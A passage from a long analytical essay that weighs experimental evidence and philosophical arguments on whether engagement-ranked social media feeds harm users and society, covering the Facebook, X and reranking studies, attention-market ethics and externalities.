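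A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could have roughly doubled the ranked feed's advantage over the time-ordered one. Suppose the time-ordered feed showed a group of users 100 untrustworthy posts. The ranked feed in the experiment would have shown them 59, or 41 fewer. If the emergency changes had removed 24 per cent of what ordinary ranking would show, ordinary ranking would have shown about 78, or only 22 fewer. This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency changes did not cover the whole three months.

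The original researchers replied that they had compared the time-ordered feed with the ranking in use at the time, and that their conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, recalled that the researchers had not discussed the measures widely.

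The criticism weakens the finding on misinformation more than the finding on polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that some of the other results might not replicate, but they offer no evidence that normal ranking would have made people more hostile. Their most useful point is that "the algorithm" changes over time. Meta could reduce exposure to bad sources when it chose to, and it later reversed many of the changes. Bagchi and colleagues cite reports from Facebook employees that the company did so to increase growth.

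Several other explanations for the lack of an effect are possible. Only about 6 per cent of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was about politics, so reordering the feed may have changed little of the political information they saw. The effects of seeing less incivility and more untrustworthy news may also have cancelled each other out. Iyer adds that participants' friends still had ranked feeds and kept sharing what they found there. Most participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiment.

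### Turning the ranking on

An experiment on X suggests that the last of these explanations deserves attention. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could run it without the company's cooperation because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a time-ordered one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the time-ordered one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off.

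The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Only effects of 0.08 or more are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
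| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among people who started on the time-ordered feed, 25 per cent of those who moved to the ranked feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not move. Switching the ranking off did not change political attitudes, which matches the result on Facebook and Instagram.

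Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in whom people followed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one, liberal posts were 3 per cent more common, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their time-ordered feed as well. People who turn ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to. If this is right, the Meta experiment could have found no effect even if ranking had influenced its participants years earlier.

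The explanation is plausible but not certain. The effects of switching the algorithm on were measured in about 1,200 people who had chosen a time-ordered feed, and they may respond differently from people who accepted the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found a difference between the effects of switching it on and off after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality. Attitudes also seem to have changed among Republicans and independents but hardly at all among Democrats.

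Whether a conservative shift is a harm depends partly on one's politics. A less partisan worry is that a company's choice of ranking can change users' opinions on a war or a criminal investigation even if they never meant to reconsider them. The experiment supports that worry for X in 2023. It does not support the common claim that ranking makes the two parties hate each other, since the measure of partisanship and affective polarisation did not change and the estimate is precise.

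It is also a rare test of whether ranking affects well-being. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate for switching ranking on is uncertain by about 0.07 standard deviations in each direction, so the test could have missed an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook.

### Is the engagement objective responsible?

X's ranked feed selected for engagement. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the time-ordered feed. But it also included posts from accounts that people didn't follow, and the experiment can't separate the effect of including those posts from the effect of ranking for engagement. The experiment also doesn't explain the feed's conservative tilt. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months, and his preferences could have shaped the ranking. But Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's ranked feed,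 introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing posts under different owners.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied the effect of hostile political posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), an experiment they first described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). They built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed as it loads, so they didn't need the company's permission. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

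The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and had 1,256 participants. All of them used their normal feed for three days, and some then had it altered for seven. In one part of the experiment, 727 people either kept their normal feed or had hostile posts moved far down it, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91 per cent. In the other, 529 people either kept their normal feed or had extra hostile posts added, which raised their exposure by 23 per cent.

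Afterwards everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than those with a normal feed did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. People with less hostile feeds also reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the researchers found no difference in emotions after the experiment.

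Piccardi and colleagues compare the change of 2.1 degrees to about three years of growth in American partisan dislike. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi gave a similar assessment, published by Science Media Centre Spain, calling the study strong and the shift meaningful. The comparison can mislead, because the national trend built up over years and has lasted, whereas Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings the day after a week-long change and don't know whether the effect persisted. The margins of error are also wide, so the benefit of seeing less hostility could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.

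The experiment shows that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. Ranking for engagement is responsible for colder feelings only if it also puts more hostile content in the feed than a reasonable alternative would. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues supports this, since the engagement ranking showed more hostility than a time-ordered feed. Together the two studies suggest that optimising for engagement exposes people to more hostile posts, which make them feel colder towards their opponents.

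However, Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranked feed with its time-ordered feed and found no effect on affective polarisation. Perhaps the two feeds differed less in hostility than the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues created, or perhaps some other part of the ranked feed, such as the extra entertainment, offset the harm. It is still reasonable to suspect that ranking for engagement increases polarisation by showing people more hostile posts, but no one has yet tested that whole chain at once.

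Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking for engagement might therefore spread hostility simply by promoting political posts. Changing the amount of hostility had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, which suggests that a platform could reduce it at little commercial cost.

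The measurements were too imprecise for that result to be encouraging. Participants reposted 1.07 per cent of posts when they saw more hostility, against 0.52 per cent in the matching normal feed. When they saw less, they reposted 0.46 per cent, against 0.74 per cent. Likes also rose with more hostility and fell with less, as a critic would predict. The sample was too small to tell whether these differences were real, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about effects much smaller than the experiment could detect.

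### From individuals to a society

Nearly all these experiments change the feed or the habits of scattered individuals while everyone around them carries on as before. A simple equation shows what this leaves out. Let *h* be the harm to one person, *x* that person's own exposure (1 if exposed, 0 if not) and *X* the share of everybody else who is exposed:

h = a + b·x + c·X

Here *a* is the person's level of distress without any social media, *b* is the effect of their own exposure, and *c* is the effect of other people's exposure. In an experiment on individuals, both groups live in the same society and face the same *X*, so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels *c* and leaves only *b*. But if the whole society goes from no exposure to full exposure, each person's harm changes by *b* + *c*.

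Suppose an experiment finds that *b* is 0.05 standard deviations. With invented values for *c*, the same finding is compatible with very different totals.

| Effect of other people's exposure | c | Experiment finds | Effect on a whole society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends stop meeting in person | +0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Users pass on useful news to non-users | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

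There are several ways *c* could matter. If a teenager gives up Instagram for six weeks, her friends still spend afternoons on their phones instead of with her, and she may miss invitations sent only on Instagram. Politicians and publishers write for the ranking that most people have, so an experiment that reorders one person's feed doesn't change what they post. If users post more outrage because they learn that it earns likes, their friends see more of it too, even those with time-ordered feeds.

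The experiments also last only between ten days and three months, while most users have had these feeds for years. Over longer periods, effects could build up, as following new accounts on X seems to do, or fade as people get used to a platform or learn to ignore what annoys them.

Averages can also hide a serious problem. A mean improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could come from everyone feeling slightly better, or from one person in ten improving by 0.6 while the rest stay the same. This is one reason a jury could properly find that a platform had injured a particular plaintiff even if it did the average user little harm.

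Even a tiny effect that was the same for everybody would matter across a large population. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and the worst-off 10 per cent need help. If everyone's distress rose by 0.06 standard deviations, about 11.1 per cent would need help, which is roughly 1.1 million more people for every 100 million users.

The value of *c* is unknown, and it could be positive, negative or close to zero. Critics who say that the experiments miss the real damage therefore still need evidence of it. Platforms that cite the small effects in their defence are also mistaken, because the experiments could not measure the total effect.

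Better evidence would come from changes that reach whole communities at once. Researchers could randomly assign schools or towns, or study places where a change takes effect at different times, as Braghieri, Levy and Makarin did with colleges. Their estimate of 0.085 is about 40 per cent larger than the 2025 estimate for Facebook, as one would expect if other people's use does some harm. But students in 2004 differed from adults in 2020 in many ways, and the two groups used very different versions of Facebook, so the gap can't be used to measure *c*.

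The table below shows how well the evidence supports each claim. Confidence refers to the claim as worded. The evidence comes from adults except where the table mentions teenagers or students.

| Claim | Best evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Facebook makes people slightly less happy | Six-week deactivation trial by Allcott and colleagues | 0.06 standard deviations | High for a small short-term effect |
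| Using Instagram makes people slightly less happy | The same researchers' Instagram trial | 0.04 overall; 0.11 for women aged 18 to 24 | Moderate overall; low for the larger effect on young women |
| Social media caused much of the rise in teenage distress | Trends and correlations; Facebook's spread through colleges | Correlations of about 0.06 to 0.20; 0.085 standard deviations among students | Low |
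| Algorithmic ranking lowers well-being | Seven-week X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues | None detected, but the estimate is imprecise | Low |
| Algorithmic ranking makes people dislike the other party more | Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram; Gauthier and colleagues on X | None detected over seven weeks to three months | Low; any short-term effect on individuals is probably small |
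| Algorithmic ranking can shift political opinions | Gauthier and colleagues | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on; none when switched off | Moderate for X in 2023; low for other platforms |
| Hostile political posts make people colder towards the other party | Ten-day reranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues | About 2 degrees out of 100 | Moderate to high for the immediate effect; low for a lasting one |
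| The engagement objective itself causes these harms | Inference from the Twitter audit and the reranking experiment | Unknown | Low |
| Engagement ranking has done large harm to society as a whole | No direct test | Unknown | Very low, and equally low for the claim that it has done none |

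## Does capturing attention wrong the user?

The harms that researchers have measured are mostly small or uncertain, but an act can wrong people without harming them. If someone secretly reads a flatmate's diary and puts it back, the flatmate is no worse off but still has a justified complaint. Several philosophers think users have a complaint against platforms that compete for their attention. Their arguments concern autonomy, exploitation and moral skill, and some rely on evidence of harm more than they first appear to.

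### The free-choice defence

A liberal defence of the attention economy starts from people's right to run their own lives:

1. People may do what they like with their own attention, including trade it for something they want.
2. Users of advertising-funded platforms freely trade some of their attention for a service they value more.
3. A free exchange that leaves both sides better off wrongs neither of them.
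4. So platforms do not wrong users by trading in their attention.

Browne and Watzl (2026, *Philosophical Studies*) reject this defence because it misdescribes what the market trades. They argue that the product is "attentional landscaping potential", the power to shape what people attend to. A landscape gardener can lay out paths and hedges so that most visitors end up at the fountain without being forced to go there. Similarly, a platform decides what stands out on the screen and sells advertisers a share of that power, for example by selling them the space after the third post in the feeds of people who like running.

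Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The free-choice defence covers only what is a person's own to trade, such as their own attention.
2. Attention markets trade in power over what other people attend to.
3. A person's freedom to direct their own attention doesn't entitle others to buy and sell power over it.
4. So users' free choice does not justify attention markets.

A defender could answer that people often choose to put themselves under someone else's power, as employees do at work and museum visitors do on a guided tour. If users know that a company picks the posts they see and sells advertising space, perhaps they have also agreed to its power over their attention.

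But such agreements normally have limits that both sides understand. Visitors who let a guide choose the paintings haven't agreed that the guide may secretly let a political party pay to choose the route. Users of a feed rarely know who has bought influence over it or what the ranking will favour next month. Each user can also consent only for themselves, whereas a buyer who can change what a million voters think about has power over an election.

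This makes the free-choice defence much weaker, but it doesn't show that platforms wrong anyone. Newspapers and schools also have power over what people attend to, so a critic still has to explain what is wrong with how platforms use or sell that power.

### Design that works against the user

In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), James Williams, a former Google strategist, asks readers to imagine a satellite navigation system that keeps taking them somewhere other than the destination they entered. Nobody would put up with this for long, but Williams thinks people put up with much the same thing from platforms. People want to do things like learn an instrument or see more of their families, while platforms want clicks and time on the site. Users are also at a disadvantage. Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, quote his warning that the intelligence that beat the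 world champion at Go now picks YouTube videos to keep people watching.

His case against this adversarial design can be put in four steps:

1. People rely on technology to help them pursue their own goals.
2. Platforms that sell attention have different goals, and use great skill to steer people towards them.
3. A technology that seems to help its users while steering them away from their goals undermines their autonomy.
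4. So platforms that sell attention undermine their users' autonomy.

However, nearly every business has different goals from its customers. A bakery wants money and its customers want bread, but nobody calls the bakery adversarial.

Williams could reply that the baker makes money by selling customers the bread they came for. A platform can sometimes make more by giving users less of what they came for, as with the padded feed in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Design is adversarial in cases like that, but profiting from someone's attention isn't enough to make it so. Many participants in *Digital Addiction* were content with their phone use, and Williams's charge is much stronger for people with serious self-control problems.

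### A right to attention

Jasper Tran (2015) and Anuj Puri (2021) argue that people have a right to attention. This is roughly a right to direct one's attention as one chooses, and not to have others distract it against one's will. One way to justify the right starts from the body:

1. People have a right against significant interference with their bodies without their consent.
2. The reasons for that right, such as people's interest in controlling their own lives, also support a right against such interference with their minds.
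3. People need attention to perceive, remember and act, so interfering with someone's attention interferes with their mind.
4. So people have a right against significant interference with their attention without their consent.

Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg (2021) argue that people have a right over their minds as well as their bodies, which they call a right to mental integrity. If kidnappers brainwash someone into joining their cause, the victim has lost control of their life as surely as if they had been locked up.

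The right has limits. A stranger's bright yellow coat may catch the eye, but the distraction is trivial. A fire alarm interrupts everyone's concentration, but for a good reason. People can also waive the right, for example by sitting in the front row at a comedy club.

Platforms can argue that their users have waived the right to attention too, since people open a feed so that it will show them things. Puri replies that personalised nudges and unnaturally attractive stimuli leave people little real choice, but there is little evidence that these techniques are that powerful. A more convincing reply is that agreeing to one distraction doesn't mean agreeing to all of them. Someone who opens Instagram at lunch has agreed to look at what it shows them then, but not obviously to a notification at three o'clock about a stranger's holiday. The right to attention therefore supports a stronger objection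 to interruptions than to the order of posts in a feed that someone has chosen to open.

Consent also means less if it is hard to withdraw. Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, describe what it took to leave Facebook around 2020. Users had to find the right entry in a menu of thirteen options and then in another of five. Those who chose to deactivate their accounts saw photographs of five friends with captions such as "Anjali will miss you". They then had to pick one of ten reasons for leaving, each of which produced a suggestion for staying. Permanent deletion took thirty days, and logging in once during that time cancelled it.

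### The Hooked model

Arguments about exploitation often begin with techniques for forming habits. Nir Eyal set out the best-known version in *Hooked* (2014), a bestselling guide for app designers. Castro and Pham summarise its four steps:

1. A trigger, such as a notification, brings the user's attention to the app.
2. The user takes a simple action in the hope of a reward, such as checking messages or opening a photograph.
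3. The reward varies. The user may find dozens of likes, or just another picture of an acquaintance's cat.
4. The user invests something in the app, such as a post, a photograph or a list of contacts, which makes another visit more likely.

Eyal considers the varying reward the most powerful part and compares it to slot machines and lotteries. People check again because the next result might be good. The investment can also start the next cycle, since a new photograph may attract comments, each of which can trigger a notification.

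Engagement ranking contributes to this cycle by choosing the posts that serve as rewards, and it can learn which mixture keeps a particular person scrolling even if no designer planned it. Other parts of the cycle have little to do with ranking. Bhargava and Velasquez also point to infinite scrolling, which removes the stopping point at the bottom of a page, and to Snapchat's "streaks", which count how many days in a row two people have exchanged pictures. A company could remove both features and still rank posts for engagement.

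Bhargava and Velasquez acknowledge that academic research on these mechanisms is very limited. Eyal's design guide shows what designers were trying to do, but it is weak evidence of how well the methods work. The same is true of a remark by Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, that the company was "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

### Insult and exploitation

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that it is wrong to design platforms in ways that addict people. They follow the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who identifies addiction by six signs: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, requires increasing amounts for the same effect, causes distress when they stop, creates conflict, and draws them back after they try to quit.

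It is unclear how many users this describes. The studies that Bhargava and Velasquez cite put addiction to social media at 8.6 per cent in a sample of young Peruvians, 12 per cent among Chinese college students and 37 per cent among Indian students. Among 313 American users, 59 per cent judged themselves addicted. Figures this far apart suggest that the studies were measuring different things.

Their basic argument is that addiction harms users by damaging capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers necessary for a life with dignity, including health, friendship and the ability to plan one's life. They answer the objection that social media also does a great deal of good by saying that platforms could provide most of that good without the addictive features. For example, friends can share photographs without an endless feed. This is a strong reply, because even a small harm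 is hard to justify if it is easy to avoid. But the argument still needs evidence that addiction causes the damage, and the large trials in which people quit social media measured the effects of ordinary use rather than addiction.

Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that platforms insult the people they injure:

1. Platforms use each person's behaviour to make the service harder for that person to put down.
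2. When this leads to addiction, the company has made users contribute to their own injury.
3. Making people contribute to their own injury for profit treats their interests as if they did not matter.
4. So platforms that addict their users demean them as well as harming them.

Unlike a cigarette, a platform adapts to the person using it. Bhargava and Velasquez compare platforms to a café whose coffee secretly becomes more addictive each time a customer buys a cup. They think this is more insulting than paternalism, because a paternalist implies that people don't know what is good for them but at least cares what is good for them.

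However, a platform can use the same data to improve its service. Spotify learns from what people play, and few listeners find that demeaning. Bhargava and Velasquez could answer that whether it is demeaning depends on how the company uses the data. A company that learns people are struggling to stop using its product, and treats this purely as good news, is using its knowledge of them against them. Even then, the company may give users' interests some weight. X's ranking formula lowers a post's score if a user is likely to hide it, though X may do this only because annoyed users leave.

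As Bhargava and Velasquez present it, the argument requires that users be harmed as well as disrespected, but a weaker version requires only the disrespect. A man who invites an old friend to dinner just to sell her insurance treats her badly, even if the policy is good. Similarly, a company that maximises the time people spend on its service and never asks whether they are glad to have spent it shows them little respect. That complaint holds even if the average harm is close to zero, but it is much less serious than a charge of addicting people.

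Their argument about exploitation uses an account by the philosopher Allen Wood, who defines exploiting people as using their weaknesses for one's own ends. This is often harmless, as when a chess player takes advantage of an opponent's mistake. It becomes wrong when it also involves disrespect:

1. It is wrong to take advantage of someone's vulnerability for one's own ends in a disrespectful way.
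2. Addicted users are vulnerable because they crave the service, and because ordinary life keeps exposing them to reminders of it.
3. Platforms profit when this craving brings users back.
4. Platforms disrespect users by making them contribute to their own addiction.
5. So platforms that addict their users wrongfully exploit them.

Reminders can revive a craving after someone has quit. A recovered gambler can avoid casinos, but a person who has given up Instagram probably still needs a phone for work and medical appointments.

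Defenders of platforms may reply that users get most of the value from the exchange. The economist William Rinehart estimated in 2021 that an average user values a year of Facebook at more than $4,500, while social media companies earned between about $5 and $200 a year per user. If exploitation means taking an unfairly large share, platforms don't seem to exploit their users. On Wood's account, though, taking a small share can still be exploitation, just as a dealer who sells drugs cheaply still takes advantage of a customer's craving. We also can't infer much from an average about the users who most want to stop.

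I find the argument weaker where it moves from the internet to social media, because many people can avoid TikTok even though most can't avoid email. Bhargava and Velasquez connect internet use with social media by suggesting that seeing a phone can revive a craving for social media, but this again assumes that heavy use resembles drug addiction.

### Four tests for a noxious market

Castro and Pham ask whether society should tolerate the attention economy in its present form. They use four tests from the philosopher Debra Satz, who examines what makes some markets "noxious" in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). A market may be noxious if it does extreme harm to individuals, damages society, involves people who poorly understand what they are choosing, or takes advantage of urgent needs that leave people unable to bargain. Failing one test badly enough can make a market noxious.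 Castro and Pham conclude that the attention economy fails all four.

The table separates the premises in both papers that need disputed evidence of harm from those that don't.

| Premise | Used by | Does it need disputed evidence of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Social media causes depression, self-harm and suicide | Castro and Pham | Yes, mainly Twenge's trends and correlations |
| Personalised media polarises and radicalises people | Castro and Pham | Yes |
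| Designers use techniques that weaken users' judgement | Castro and Pham | No, but it needs evidence that the techniques work |
| Many people can't realistically stay off social media | Castro and Pham | No |
| Addiction damages health, work and friendships | Bhargava and Velasquez | Yes |
| Platforms could provide their benefits without addictive features | Bhargava and Velasquez | No |
| Platforms use people's own data to keep them using the service | Bhargava and Velasquez | No |
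| Doing so makes people contribute to their own injury | Bhargava and Velasquez | Yes |

Another problem with Castro and Pham's evidence of harm to society is that one of their main examples concerns 8chan, a message board without a personalised feed. The man who murdered about 50 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 was a regular there. His case shows that extremists can find and encourage one another online, but it doesn't show that ranking for engagement radicalised him.

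Castro and Pham's argument about vulnerability is stronger. In 2015, 97 per cent of American students in their final year of school used social media, and one teenager told Twenge that people who stayed off it might miss out on plans. Castro and Pham add that many adults need these services for work, or to hear about events such as weddings.

Satz had more desperate needs in mind, such as those of people who accept sweatshop work. Missing a party isn't comparable, but repeated exclusion can still be serious for a fifteen-year-old. The lack of a realistic alternative also undermines the free-choice defence, because a company doesn't have to offer good terms to people who would lose too much by leaving. But this criticism is more about the power of large networks than about ranking. If Instagram switched to a time-ordered feed, teenagers would find it just as hard to leave, because their friends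 would still be there.

### Losing a moral skill

A feed may make people worse at noticing what they ought to notice, even if it leaves them cheerful and free to leave. Schuster and Lazar (2024) raise this concern in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*. They argue that people have duties of attention as well as duties to act. Suppose a babysitter spends the evening staring at a phone while the child happily goes to bed alone. The babysitter has been negligent, even though nothing bad happens.

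Schuster and Lazar judge attention by what people attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. A good friend notices when someone is depressed and gives that more thought than celebrity gossip. The friend does this out of concern, not because the details are entertaining.

Their argument about recommender systems is:

1. Attending well is a moral skill, which people develop and maintain through practice.
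2. Recommender systems increasingly direct people's attention for them, towards whatever they are likely to engage with.
3. When a machine takes over a task, people tend to lose the skill and to stop checking the machine's work.
4. So relying on recommender systems is likely to weaken people's ability to attend to what matters morally.

The evidence for the third premise comes from other kinds of automation. People who use semi-autonomous cars, for example, often stop watching the road closely enough to step in when the system fails. Feeds might also train people badly. Moralised posts tend to draw more engagement than neutral ones, so a ranking system can keep provoking outrage whether or not it is warranted.

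Better recommendations would solve only part of the problem. Even if a feed always showed people their friends' important news, someone might forget a depressed friend as soon as her posts disappeared. Schuster and Lazar would say that this friendship had been weak all along. An accountant loses little by letting a spreadsheet do the sums, because only the answer matters. But paying attention to someone is part of being their friend, so a machine can't do all of it for us.

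Schuster and Lazar admit that their evidence is indirect and correlational. They reply that platforms have not given independent researchers the access needed for better studies, and shouldn't escape criticism because those studies are missing. That is fair, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. Researchers could test part of it without the companies' help. They could change people's feeds for several months with a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, then see whether the participants became better at noticing their friends' troubles.

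Recommender systems may also help people attend to what matters. Without a feed, someone with friends in five countries might never hear that one of them had been bereaved. Schuster and Lazar accept that people can use feeds this way if they stay alert to what the system leaves out, but doubt that this is easy.

Feeds could weaken the skill without platforms wronging their users. Satellite navigation probably makes drivers worse at finding their way, but few people think its makers have wronged them. Critics of platforms would have to argue that this skill matters more than finding one's way, and that users never knowingly agreed to risk it. The depressed friend also has a complaint, but mainly against the person who stopped noticing her.

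### Have users lost control?

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, objects that much of this literature exaggerates how far technology controls people. White finds the same underlying argument in the work of Williams, Castro and Pham, Bhargava and Velasquez, and others:

1. Some stimuli capture people's attention automatically, and people can't prevent it.
2. Persuasive design captures attention in this way.
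3. Losing control of one's attention over a long period is harmful.
4. So persuasive design harms people by taking away control of their attention.

White's main objection is that this relies on an outdated account of attention. Psychologists used to divide attention into a voluntary kind, which follows a person's goals, and an automatic kind, which responds to things like flashes and loud noises. More recent work shows that attention also depends on past experience, emotion and motivation. People can also learn to ignore things. White cites figures from Tim Hwang's *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) showing that 44 per cent of viewers clicked on early banner advertisements in 1994, while fewer than 1 per cent do now.

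Other figures White cites also make advertising look ineffective. Industry reports suggest that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental. Hwang describes a 2009 study in which 8 per cent of users made 85 per cent of the clicks, and a 2013 study of more than a million customers that found online advertisements had little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40.

These figures are good evidence against the idea that online advertisers can make people buy things. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that feeds can capture people's attention, because a person can ignore every advertisement and still scroll for two hours.

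Many accounts also assume that addicts can't help what they do. The philosopher Hanna Pickard has criticised this assumption, and experiments count against it. In laboratory studies by Carl Hart and others, regular cocaine users often chose a small sum of money over another dose. People who use their phones too much also respond to incentives. The large effect of small payments in *Digital Addiction* would be hard to explain if people had no control at all.

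But the argument that platforms exploit users can survive White's criticism if critics drop the comparison with drug addiction, because a company can take advantage of a weakness that falls well short of compulsion. The participants who chose to limit their own use could resist the apps, but expected to do so less often than they wanted. Williams should similarly drop his description of willpower as a limited resource that technology uses up. Psychologists have increasingly doubted that theory, and his point about conflicting goals doesn't depend on it.

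White still thinks that platforms do harm, and uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse to explain how. Someone joins Twitter to make friends and sees a follower count. The number is clearer than friendship, so the person gradually starts pursuing the number instead. Because people look for what they value, they pay less attention to experiences that might remind them why they wanted friends, and although they could still turn their attention to those experiences, they no longer feel much reason to.

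In support, White cites experiments in which people learned to associate a colour with winning money. The colour later slowed them down in a different task, even though it no longer mattered. These results show that rewards can affect what people notice, but they are far from showing that likes can change what someone cares about. They also give some support to the critics White opposes, since the colour distracted people from what they were trying to do.

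The theory fits people who post better than those who only watch. A TikTok user who has never uploaded a video has no follower count to try to increase, though they may still spend more of their evening on the feed than they intended.

### A feed, a novel and a newspaper

An argument against feeds is probably mistaken if it also condemns every gripping book and popular newspaper. If holding people's attention were wrong in itself, thriller writers would be wronging their readers when they end chapters at moments of danger to keep them up too late. Paying for media with advertising also long predates feeds. As Castro and Pham note, the *New York Sun* adopted this model in the 1830s.

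Unlike a feed, a novel doesn't change in response to the person reading it. Authors can respond to readers as a group, as Dickens did when disappointing sales of *Martin Chuzzlewit* led him to send its hero to America. But he couldn't write a different chapter for each reader after seeing where that person's interest flagged. A feed can do something close to this within minutes. Adapting to people isn't wrong in itself, though, since good teachers do it constantly.

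Novels also end, and a publisher who has sold a copy earns nothing extra if the buyer reads until three in the morning. Newspapers and talk radio are closer to feeds because they sell their audience's attention to advertisers. Castro and Pham think feeds are worse than talk radio, partly because a listener can turn the radio off, whereas a phone keeps sending notifications and often has to stay on for work.

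A newspaper's choices are also easier to criticise than a recommender system's. Everyone who buys the paper sees the same front page and can ask the editor to defend it, but hardly anyone sees another person's feed. Schuster and Lazar add that even the engineers can't turn a neural network's predictions into reasons that a user could consider and accept.

None of these differences alone makes a feed wrong. They matter because they make it easier to influence people in ways they would reject if they understood it. Readers who learn how cliffhangers work usually go on enjoying them, and many choose thrillers for them. Suppose instead that a feed detects that a woman usually puts her phone down at eleven, and starts holding back the funniest video until 10:58. Some users might be amused and want this to continue. But if she has been trying to get to bed earlier, she could fairly complain that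 the company was using what it knew about her to defeat her plans, even if she slept well enough afterwards.

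## Who should bear the costs that fall on other people?

Someone who stays up late scrolling at least chose to open the feed, but feeds also harm people who have never used them. Clearer terms or more self-control among users wouldn't necessarily protect these people, because a user who enjoys every minute on a platform can still pass on a rumour that ruins a restaurant.

These costs are externalities, and a company that ranks for engagement has little financial reason to count them. INET's *Failed State, Failed Market* points out that advertisers pay for reach and targeting but not for the social damage that comes with them.

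### Who the third parties are

The clearest examples of people who bear these costs are the targets of abuse, who may never have joined the site where it spreads. *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, by Acemoglu and Johnson, cites research by Müller and Schwarz, who found that Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims led to a rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes. This is evidence that a president's words on a large network can cause harm, but it doesn't show how much the network's ranking of posts contributed.

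If feeds mislead some voters, people who never use feeds are harmed too, because everyone lives under the elected government. However, there is still little evidence that feed ranking has made politics worse.

Other media are a more doubtful case. A newspaper that loses its advertisers to Instagram is like a bakery that loses customers to a better one across the street. Economists don't normally think the winner should pay for such losses, because customers gain from the competition. The public may have a better complaint if the local paper closes and nobody watches the council. But feeds can also send readers to the news. The Technology Policy Institute's *Do Policymakers Understand the Symbiosis of News and Social Media* reports the think tank's own estimate that each minute on social media leads to another 0.12 minutes on news, though the extra readers may not replace the lost advertising.

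*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) lists reduced control over one's own actions, poor sleep and depression among the externalities of the attention economy, but these mostly harm the user. Economists call a harm that people impose on their own later selves an internality. Some of these harms also impose costs on outsiders, for example when taxpayers fund a user's medical treatment. Children are harder to classify, since they use the service but can't agree to its terms as an adult can.

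That leaves people who stay off a platform and lose out because their friends are on it.

### The collective trap

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this cost among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked what each student would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks, first alone and then with others.

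For the first question, students chose repeatedly between keeping their account and deactivating it for a stated sum, until their answers narrowed their price to a $20 range. The researchers told them that a computer would draw a payment at random, and that a selected student would receive it if it was above their price. This rewards honesty, because a student who would quit for $50 but asks for $100 would miss an $80 offer.

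The second question was the same, except that the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students at the university to quit for money.

For the third, the researchers said that one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participating students, including the one deciding, would deactivate or keep their accounts. The others would receive just enough to make up for their loss, so the student deciding didn't have to worry about hurting them. Students who chose deactivation for everyone then said how much money they would turn down to get it.

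| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs once the others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would give up for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| What a non-user would give up for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

Most users wanted to be paid to leave the platform if everyone else stayed, but 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave.

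We can see why by rearranging the averages. If life with nobody on TikTok is worth zero to a student, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, and quitting alone is worth −$79, which is $55 less. If the others quit and the student stays, TikTok is worth $39.

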